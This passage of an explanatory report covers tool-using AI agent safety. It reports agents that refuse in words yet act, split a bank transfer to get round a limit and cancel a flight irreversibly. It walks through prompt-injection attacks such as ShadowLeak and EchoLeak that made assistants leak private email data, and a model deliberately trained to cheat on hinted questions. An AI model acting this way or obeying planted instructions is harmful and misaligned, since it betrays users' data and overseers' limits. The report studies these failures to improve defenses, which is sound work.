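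Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven smaller models harmful requests and found that 33.6% of their tool calls came with a written refusal. The only tool fetched a web page, so the call itself did no damage, but on average 74.5% of the answers that followed such calls were harmful. Mistral 7B seldom called the tool, but when it made no call, it still gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time.

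The gap is avoidable. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models requests that were clearly wrong but sounded like ordinary office work, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. The models had tools that could read and change records. In 8.57% of the cases with a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected while pursuing the harmful action anyway. That share is uncertain because the AI judge sometimes confused these cases with plain compliance. A correction based on human labels gives 12.9%, with a plausible range from 5% to 24%.

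Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls on any of the roughly 6,500 harmful requests that each received. Gemini also completed all 110 of its legitimate tasks, so it wasn't simply avoiding tools. Across all 30 models, harmful actions rose from 2.76% of trials to 13.64% when the researchers removed a short passage about ethics from the instructions.

### When the request looks innocent

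A model is less likely to refuse when nothing in the request sounds wrong. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) put Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in charge of a simulated bank account. The rules allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and banned splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and described it as an internal correction. The model refused in chat, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

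With tools, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 85% of cases and Mistral in 76% when the prompt made the transfer sound like an internal adjustment. On plain requests, the rates were 63% and 0%. In chat, Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of prompt, although the paper's summary describes both models as perfectly compliant there. The chat and tool rates are also not quite comparable, because one measures what the models said and the other measures transfers.

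Yu and colleagues also warn that counting only completed transfers can hide attempts. On requests that needed some arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the bank's software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases when the software allowed them. Blocked attempts can't explain the difference, because the software blocked nothing in the runs with the lower figure. The model may have behaved differently in the two settings.

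Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggles when the reason to hold back is less obvious. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one task and decline or ask a question in the other, for example because two sources conflict. Gemini handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, the best result among 17 models. Thirteen models scored below 50%, while choosing at random whether to act would score at most 25%. Some agents declined only after taking an irreversible step. One cancelled a customer's flight before finding that it could not book the replacement.

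### Tools that can only look at pictures

Tools can weaken refusals even when the tools themselves are harmless. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that handle both pictures and text. A typical request paired a picture of someone picking a pocket with a question about how to do it. The tools could zoom in on the picture, label its contents, read any writing in it or run code on it, so only the model's written answer could do harm.

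Without tools, the models failed to refuse 32.3% of harmful requests on average. With tools, the rate was 5.7 percentage points higher, and every model refused less often on all three sets of requests. GLM-5V-Turbo's rate rose the most, by 12.6 points, while GPT-5.4's rose by only 2.3 points, from 14.6%. Most of the changes in the studies of harmful actions were much larger.

The wording of the instructions explains little of the rise. Among the five commercial models, the rise was 4.2 points with the usual instructions and 3.8 with much shorter ones. The researchers also compared the real zoom tool with a fake one that always returned the original picture. Models failed to refuse 34.0% of requests with one tool and 34.2% with the other, so cutting the harmful part out of view in a close-up did not cause the failures.

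One of the two explanations Takehi and colleagues suggest is context dilution. Each tool result adds material between the request and the final answer, so the harmful request may have less influence on what the model writes. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool calls and rose as it made more. But the models chose how many calls to make, and a model that is already going to refuse doesn't need to keep zooming in. The refusals may therefore explain the low number of calls rather than result from it.

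A second experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed. They repeated the original request and picture just before the final answer, which lowered the failure rate by an average of 7.6%. If that figure is a relative change, the repetition undid about half of the average rise in failures, and if it is in percentage points, the repetition more than undid the rise. But repeating the request might also make a model without tools refuse more often, in which case the benefit would not be specific to context dilution.

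The other explanation is displaced focus, in which tool results lead the model to describe the picture instead of judging the request. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, 52.3% of the replies with tools opened by describing the picture, compared with about 19% of those without. All of these replies still ended in a refusal, so a model can open with a description and still refuse. If safety training acts mainly on the first few words, such an opening could still make refusal less likely, but nobody has tested that here. Displaced focus is closer to a guess than context dilution, which has moderate support.

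### Should the model refuse, or should it lack permission?

Some researchers think that refusal is the wrong way to make actions safe. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, point out that when a model writes dangerous instructions, the harm is in the text, so refusing to write it prevents the harm. A command to delete an account contains nothing harmful in itself. What matters is whether the user had the right to order the deletion. If A is everything the user has authorised, and auth(a) is the authority that an action a uses, a safe action must satisfy

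auth(a) ⊆ A

so that the action uses no authority beyond what the user granted. A score based on refusals cannot detect a breach of this condition. Suppose a user asks an agent to share one folder. An agent that shares the folder and an agent that opens the whole account have both complied with a harmless request, so both get full marks.

Li and Zhao argue that the model usually can't see what the user has authorised, so training can teach it only to react to surface features of a request. They cite a model that had been trained to resist hostile instructions. It carried out dangerous requests hidden in retrieved content, such as deleting a user account, in 78% of cases, whereas the version without this training refused. They want software outside the model to check every tool call and allow only the access the task needs, a principle called least privilege. *Small agents should know what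 their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, an existing guard of this kind that applies written rules to each call.

The bank experiment supports outside checks, but for a slightly different reason than Li and Zhao's. The models broke the transfer limit even though they had been told about it, so missing information wasn't the problem. A check on each payment would have stopped the $2,000 transfer but not the two for $1,000, unless it also tracked the total. Cartagena and Teixeira tested outside checks directly. With neutral instructions, blocking forbidden tool calls reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model, although the models attempted such calls about as often as before.

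Permissions can't block every harmful action, because the user is allowed to take some of them. A hiring manager normally has permission to filter candidates, so a check on access alone would let through a filter that shows only men. To stop it, someone would have to write a rule about that filter in advance, or the model would have to recognise the problem. Li and Zhao themselves list specifying authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

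Their claim that training cannot make actions safe also looks too strong. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. In three models, calls in response to harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. The other four gave no clean result, because three stopped making harmless calls or produced broken ones, and the fourth made noticeably fewer harmless calls. Each result comes from a single training run, but refusal training evidently can carry over to tool calls in some models.

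Microsoft researchers have more directly trained agents to decide whether to act. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a method in which an agent plans its next step, can write out a safety check, and then either acts or calls a tool that refuses and ends the task. During training, the agent attempts each task four times, and an AI judge compares the attempts in pairs. Training then favours the attempts that win most often. The judge sees every tool call, so it can penalise a harmful step even if the final answer looks fine.

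The table gives results on tasks that were not part of the training. The harm score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received only the new instructions and the refusal tool, not the training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 87% | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% → 89% | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% |
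| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98% → 98% | 0.02 → 0.03 | 34% → 39% |
| GPT-4o | 0% → 92% | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0% → 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0% → 91% | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0% → 24% |

Only one of the four trained models, Qwen2.5, became clearly safer on these tasks. Its harm score halved and was below the untrained model's in all six repeat runs. Phi-4 had been refusing far too many harmless tasks, and training made it more useful but less safe. Qwen3 4B mainly became more reliable, completing 85% of harmless tasks on another test, up from 44%. The refusal rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 probably overstate the change, because these models had no refusal tool to call at first. GPT-5's harm score was already low and fell by much less than its refusal rate rose.

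The written safety check seems to help Qwen2.5 refuse harmful tasks. A version trained with the refusal tool but without the check refused 59% of them, compared with 87% for the version trained with both. But Qwen3 4B wrote a separate check on only 0.1% of its turns, so its improvement must have come from other parts of the training. Agarwal and colleagues caution that a model's action need not follow from the check it has just written.

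Other groups are training agents in similar ways. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a method that teaches an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. An agent trained like this can also work behind a permission check. The pharmacy chain could restrict its email tool to the address in a customer's file, so that the model couldn't send her records to a stranger even if it made a bad decision. The model would still have to judge whether an employee's message to that customer was appropriate.

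## Why do fixed security holes in tool-using assistants reopen?

Security holes in tool-using assistants reopen because most fixes block one way of stealing data but leave the model about as easy to mislead as before. Suppose an employee asks the pharmacy assistant to summarise the morning's email, and a stranger has hidden instructions in one of the messages. The assistant may follow them as if the employee had written them. Researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike a harmful request from the user, it doesn't require the user to mean any harm, and the user is often the victim.

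### Instructions and data in one stream

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an explanation of the cause by David C, one of its technical directors. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the problem with SQL injection, an attack that troubled websites for years. A shop's website might insert whatever a visitor types into a database command written in a language called SQL. On a careless site, a visitor could type part of a command instead of a name, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

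A language model has no separate channel of this kind. The surrounding program joins the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the emails into one sequence of words or word pieces, x₁ to xₜ, and the model calculates

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

which is the probability of each possible next piece, given everything before it. Nothing in this calculation records who wrote which part. Developers can put markers around the emails and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers belong to the same sequence, and whether the model respects them depends on its training, just as refusals do.

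David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in her CV telling the model to approve it. To the recruiter, the CV is data and the scoring rules are instructions, but the model receives both as text to continue.

### Why the flaw matters more once a model can act

In plain chat, the user normally writes or pastes all the text herself and reads the reply. If she pastes in an article with a hidden instruction, she usually gets a strange summary.

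An attacker needs more than a misled model to steal data. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. By June 2025, he had seen attacks of this type in a dozen products.

An assistant connected to an inbox meets the first two conditions, because the inbox is private and anyone can send an email to it. Web access meets the third, because opening a web address sends the whole address, including any data in it, to the site's owner. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that an assistant may open addresses in the background, for instance to load a picture, so the user may never notice.

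The model was just as easy to mislead in the chat window, but there it had access to little data worth stealing and had no way to send it anywhere.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The security company Radware demonstrated such a theft against Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and a user's connected accounts to write reports. Radware named the hole ShadowLeak. Its researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to the agent. When the user later gave the agent a task involving the inbox, the agent read the email and sent private information to an outside server, even if the user had never opened the email. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports that a simple version of the attack worked about half the time and that more persuasive versions worked considerably more often.

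OpenAI's fix closed the channel that the researchers had used. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the fix stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so the agent could no longer add private data to them. Zvika Babo, one of the two lead researchers on ShadowLeak, then found a way to leak data through addresses that ChatGPT opened unaltered, a hole that Radware (2026) called ZombieAgent. In one version, the planted instructions stayed in ChatGPT's long-term memory and could keep leaking data in later conversations.

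The dates below come from Radware and Infosecurity Magazine, except those of the two fixes. The first fix's date comes from ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), and the second's comes from TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak to OpenAI |
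| Early August 2025 | OpenAI fixes ShadowLeak |
| 3 September 2025 | OpenAI tells Radware about the fix |
| 18 September 2025 | Radware makes ShadowLeak public |
| September 2025 | Babo reports a way round the fix |
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI fixes ZombieAgent |
| 8 January 2026 | Radware makes ZombieAgent public |

The first fix lasted less than two months before a researcher reported a way around it, and OpenAI took about three months to produce the second.

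Babo found another way to cause the same harm by exploiting the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, the underlying flaw that had been there throughout. Nobody had undone the first fix, and ChatGPT still refused to alter addresses, so ZombieAgent isn't a returning flaw by this report's definitions.

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI described a broader safeguard, which checks whether an exact web address appears in an index of public pages before an agent opens it automatically. OpenAI builds the index without access to anyone's conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. If the address is missing, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI doesn't mention ZombieAgent, but the safeguard covers the same channel more fully than a ban on altering addresses. It is meant to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. OpenAI says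 it doesn't guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions.

ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent were both demonstrations by researchers, and Radware names no victims of either. A Radware executive said that attackers "are already exploiting" companies' inability to see what their agents do, but the announcement gives no example, and Radware sells security products. The lack of known victims is weaker evidence than usual that no attacks occurred, because the data left from OpenAI's servers and a company that lost some would have found no trace in its own records.

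### The same flaw in Microsoft's assistant

Microsoft had a similar problem with 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and its other office programs. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the security company Aim found the hole, called EchoLeak, in January 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot collect internal data and pass it to the sender, again without the user clicking on anything.

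Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim waited until the fix was complete and published its findings on 11 June, a week before Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said five months was a very long time for such a repair, and that part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of problem to them.

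As far as anyone has shown, EchoLeak was also a demonstration. Microsoft said no customers were affected. The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency made three days after publication, which lists exploitation as "none".

Two more holes of this type followed, both found by the security company Varonis and described in The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft patched the first, Reprompt, in January 2026. The second, SearchLeak, became public in June 2026 and could expose emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. It combined prompt injection with two web flaws of kinds that security teams have dealt with for years. Microsoft says it has no evidence that anyone used SearchLeak maliciously.

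The three Copilot attacks probably had one cause that kept appearing in different places. The Next Web presents them as a series in which each attack got past the previous fix, but by its own account, Reprompt affected the personal version of Copilot, EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected the business version, and the attacks reached the model by different routes.

The ChatGPT and Copilot cases seem to stem from a weakness that most language models share. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so a weakness specific to those models could explain both cases, but models from Anthropic and Google also follow planted instructions in tests.

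### Fixing the product or fixing the model

As far as the companies have explained, every repair described so far changed the product. A rule in the surrounding software can be completely reliable for the route it covers, but it has no effect on other routes, and each new tool can add one.

A fix to the model would stop it from following instructions in text that it should treat as data. That would protect all routes at once, including those nobody has found yet. Companies that build on the model would get the fix too, although later fine-tuning might weaken it. OpenAI's address checks, like any filter outside the weights, don't come with a downloaded model.

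OpenAI tries to fix the model by training it against simulated attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker proposes an instruction to plant, receives a simulation of the agent's response, and revises its attempt. OpenAI rewards it for successful attacks, so it improves. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to ignore the attacks that worked.

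OpenAI doesn't expect this to remove the cause, and wrote in the same post that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The NCSC had reached a similar view two weeks earlier. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that developers will never deal with prompt injection as thoroughly as they did with the database problem. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

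Gruss also blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, but he is somewhat more hopeful. He told Goldman that a redesign could separate the two more clearly, either inside the model or in the application around it.

The NCSC's argument is a strong reason to doubt any promise of complete protection, but it is less useful for predicting how often attacks will succeed. Models also have no built-in distinction between harmless questions and dangerous ones, yet training has taught many of them to refuse undisguised harmful requests almost every time. They could learn to separate instructions from data about as reliably, though some attacks would still get through.

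### How often do injections succeed now?

The lowest published failure rates have fallen a great deal since those statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of the earlier rate.

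The table shows how often attackers succeeded against Anthropic's models. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models. The figures come from reports on Anthropic's system cards in The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and its coverage of Opus 4.8 and 5) and VentureBeat (Opus 4.6). The tests differ, so only figures from the same test can show progress.

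| Model | Test | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code in a restricted setting | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 |
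| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

An attacker had no success against Opus 4.6 in one application and a 78.6% chance of success in another, though both used the same weights. A company building on an existing model therefore can't assume that its product will match the attack success rate in the model's system card.

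Repeated attempts make a large difference, though a smaller one than simple arithmetic suggests. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

which gives 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Attempts are evidently not independent. Probably some targets give way quickly and others withstand almost anything, so a single average hides a few badly exposed tasks.

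The lowest rates may also understate the risk. Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 browser scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try. OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra and to test it internally, so a person with a different approach might succeed more often.

Attacks that arrive in outside content remain harder to resist than those a user types. Astra failed 0.01% of tests in which the user tried to override the developer's instructions and 0.21% of those in which the attack came from outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in Astra's predecessor.

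A rate of 0.21% is low enough to change what an assistant can reasonably be allowed to do, but an attacker can send the same email to many companies. If 10,000 assistants as robust as Astra each read an email as effective as OpenAI's test attacks, about 21 would follow its instructions. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those assistants can do next.

### Limiting what an agent can do after reading

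A growing number of security specialists want developers to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and to limit the damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to her and a few will fool her, so the company's software caps her refunds.

Filters that look for malicious text are a poor substitute. OpenAI says they usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. David C notes that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases can't cover them all.

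He recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If U is everything the employee may do, and S₁, S₂ and so on are what the authors of the texts may do, then after reading them the agent may do only

U ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ …

which means the actions that all of them are entitled to take. Li and Zhao's condition for a safe action, that it uses no authority beyond what the user granted, stays in place, but the granted authority shrinks as the agent reads. Each new text can reduce it and none can increase it. A stranger has no right to read the chain's other emails, so an agent that had just read a stranger's message couldn't read them either, and instructions like ShadowLeak's would have nothing to steal.

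The rule makes the assistant much less useful. Suppose a supplier emails the pharmacy chain about a shortage of an antibiotic. A helpful assistant would check the stock in every branch and draft an order for a substitute. But the supplier has no right to see the chain's stock, so under the rule the assistant has to stop and hand the email to an employee. Summarizing the whole inbox is even harder, because the assistant would have to read each message in a separate session, and the program that joins the results would have to treat them as untrusted text too.

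Radware suggests a less strict version, which gives reading and acting separate permissions and separate accounts. The pharmacy chain could have a copy of the model without tools read each email and choose a description from a short list, such as "asks whether a prescription is ready". Ordinary software would then look up the answer and send it to the address in the customer's file. A planted instruction could make the model choose the wrong description, but it couldn't add a new action to the list. The assistant also couldn't handle any request that the chain hadn't foreseen.

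Asking the user to approve risky steps preserves more of the assistant's usefulness. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, OpenAI's software either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. Asking for confirmation works only if the user reads the request. OpenAI rejected a strict list of approved websites partly because frequent false alarms can lead people to click through warnings without thinking.

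OpenAI's advice to Atlas users also makes the agent less useful. The company recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites where possible and giving it narrow tasks instead of open-ended ones like reviewing the inbox and doing whatever is needed. The ability to handle open-ended tasks is much of what makes an agent attractive.

The pharmacy chain can choose differently for each action. If a planted email makes the assistant sort a message into the wrong folder, an employee can move it back, so a robust model may be enough protection. But if the assistant sends a customer's medical record to a stranger, nobody can get it back, so the software should prevent the assistant from sending it even when the model has been misled.

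## Can a fix be made to last?

Some fixes last much longer than others, depending largely on the stage at which the developer makes them. A laboratory can filter dangerous material out of the training text or change its safety training. A company that builds on the released model can only repair its own copy, usually after fine-tuning. Filtering has held up best in tests so far, but it addresses few kinds of flaw, and a laboratory that makes a mistake in filtering has to train the model again.

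### Keeping material out of the training text

Unlearning often fails because the deleted knowledge is still in the weights, and training on other subjects can make it usable again. If a model never read about a subject, later training has to teach the subject almost from the beginning, using examples that cover it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on a filtered version. The filter first keeps every document with fewer than two listed terms, such as "pathogen", which is about 92% of the total. A small language model then rates the remaining documents, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold.

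For most of the training text, the researchers used only the list and dropped every document with two or more of its terms. For a smaller, final portion, they compared the list alone, which removed 9.4% of the documents, with both stages together, which removed 5.0%. The second stage added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

On the standard multiple-choice test of the subject, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so a model's score can overstate what it knows. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

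The filtered models also held up when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on text about the dangerous topics for up to 10,000 steps. They withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied later in training. The researchers ran this attack four times, always with the same learning rate and batch size, so a wider search might find a more effective attack.

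Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the test closest to ordinary use, brought back none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models. An alternative method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working under the same training.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, this lowered the share of tasks solved only from 90.5%, for a version trained with the material, to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

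The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. But Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7% of the tasks, so the cuts moved Kimi from ahead of that model to behind it.

The small effect has two likely causes. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks. Breaking into software also depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The scores don't show whether fine-tuning on attack material would restore the missing 9.5 points.

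### What filtering cannot reach

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, although the researchers point out that a person with the same tool could read them without the model's help.

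Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training text, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

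Filtering also works only if a program can recognise the material to remove. No particular set of documents teaches a model to obey instructions planted in an email, and stereotypes about names and jobs appear in too much ordinary writing to filter out. Removing dangerous knowledge can make a system worse at its job. The pharmacy assistant, for example, has to know which doses can kill.

### Training a model to recover from a bad start

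*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) presents PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), a method for fixing flaws in a model's behaviour. It builds on the finding that safety training mostly changes the opening words of a reply. If so, a model may have no practice in recovering once an answer has gone wrong.

PEARL has three stages:

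1. The developer collects bad answers from the misbehaving model, using an automatic judge to pick them out.
2. Optionally, the developer fine-tunes the model briefly on good answers, so that it behaves well at least some of the time.
3. The model practises. For each prompt, it writes several answers from the beginning and several more that continue a piece of a bad answer, cut off at a random point. The judge, or a simple check of the final answer, scores only what the model adds, and training favours the better attempts.

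In the last stage, the training program compares each attempt only with others from the same starting point:

A = (r − μ) ÷ σ

Here r is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Suppose the model continues a bad opening four times. It recovers once (score +1) and misbehaves three times (score −1). The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the recovery gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes recovery more likely. If the program pooled all the attempts, the easy cases in which the model starts afresh and behaves well could mask this signal.

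To test PEARL, the researchers first gave models a flaw on purpose. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given the answer. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The cheating rate is the share of questions on which the model answers correctly without the hint but gives the hinted answer with it. The training raised this rate from 26.1% in OpenAI's original model to 70.3%.

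The table shows the rate after three fixes and again after two kinds of further training. The unrelated training used 6,000 examples of general reasoning.

| Fix | Right after the fix | After unrelated training | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

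PEARL has the lowest rate in every column, and the model kept its accuracy on questions without hints (58.7%, compared with 57.5% for the original). But unrelated training roughly doubled the rate for all three fixes. PEARL's advantage after that training comes mostly from having removed more of the flaw initially, rather than from slowing its return in relative terms. These rates reflect only a few questions. Each is an average over three runs of about 110 questions, so 2.0% is two or three questions per run and 4.1% is four or five.

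Apparently the model has to practise recovering from bad openings itself, because exposure to them was not enough. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on bad answers that someone had cut short and corrected, as earlier work on shallow safety training had suggested. This left the cheating rate at 8.4%, but it rose to 35.4% after the model was given new examples of cheating, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

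### Where PEARL did not win

With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, PEARL had little or no advantage in durability. The unrelated training raised the cheating rate from 3.9% to 4.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 1.6% to 4.0% with PEARL. After training on 2,000 new examples of cheating, ordinary fine-tuning held up better. He et al. think this is because the cheating depends on a recognisable hint, so a developer can write training examples aimed directly at it.

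They also tested a flaw with no such cue. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This flaw did not return after unrelated training. After ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples, 3.6% of answers were still misaligned, and further training on the 6,000 reasoning examples lowered this to 0.9%. With PEARL, the rate stayed at about 0.1%.

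PEARL initially removed more of this flaw than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the repairs differed in durability only when the researchers trained the repaired models on insecure code again. After 18,000 examples, the misalignment rate was 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and below 2% with PEARL. The same AI model judged answers during PEARL's training and in this test, so the model trained with PEARL might only have learned to give answers that this judge rates well. This is unlikely, because PEARL's misalignment rate was at most 1.4% with three other judges.

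PEARL requires more than ordinary fine-tuning. The developer needs a copy of the model that misbehaves often enough to supply bad answers, and a judge that can recognise them. In the most thorough version, the model also writes 24 answers to every prompt during each round of practice. The method would be poorly suited to flaws that are hard to score automatically, such as slightly worse advice for some patients.

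### Safeguards meant to resist tampering

Some laboratories and universities have a more ambitious goal, a released model that keeps its safety training even if someone deliberately tries to remove it. Ordinary safety training looks for weights θ that make the error on safe answers, L(θ), as small as possible. A method called TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the training. If T(θ) stands for the weights after such an attack, TAR tries to reduce

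L(T(θ))

which is the error that remains once the attacker has finished. The weakness lies in T. The developer can simulate only some attacks, and a real attacker is free to choose a different one.

Outside testers have found these safeguards much weaker than their developers reported. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies which found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning attacks and made models less fluent and less capable at other tasks. One of the two is a 2025 critique by Xiangyu Qi and others of how researchers test durability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers of such methods often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best safeguards lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

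Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make these tests comparable. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened. For each combination of model and tampering method, they searched through 40 trials with different training settings. They scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. They ignored any attack that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than 10%, because a badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker.

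For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. A lab that publishes a model's weights should therefore assume that a determined person can remove the model's refusals. The test focused on refusals, so it doesn't contradict the results for filtered training text.

This worst case is weak evidence of what would happen at the pharmacy chain. Hossain and colleagues report the most harmful result of many attempts, which is the right measure for an attacker, who would also keep the most harmful one. A company that fine-tunes in good faith makes one or two attempts and isn't looking for the most harmful settings. A safeguard could fail this test and still survive fine-tuning on the chain's staff questions.

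### One patch for a whole model family

Repairs are easier to make after fine-tuning, because they don't need to survive it. The company can apply them as the last step and repeat them after the next round of training.

Han and Takahashi, who audited public derivatives of Llama and Qwen, also designed such a repair, called the Safety Direction Adapter. They make one patch from the original chat model and use it on any derivative in the same family. They calculate a safety direction v the same way as a refusal direction, from the chat model's activity on several thousand harmful and harmless prompts, and scale it to length 1. For the smaller models, this takes one or two minutes on a single older chip.

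The patch then changes selected grids of weights W in the derivative, so that an input x produces

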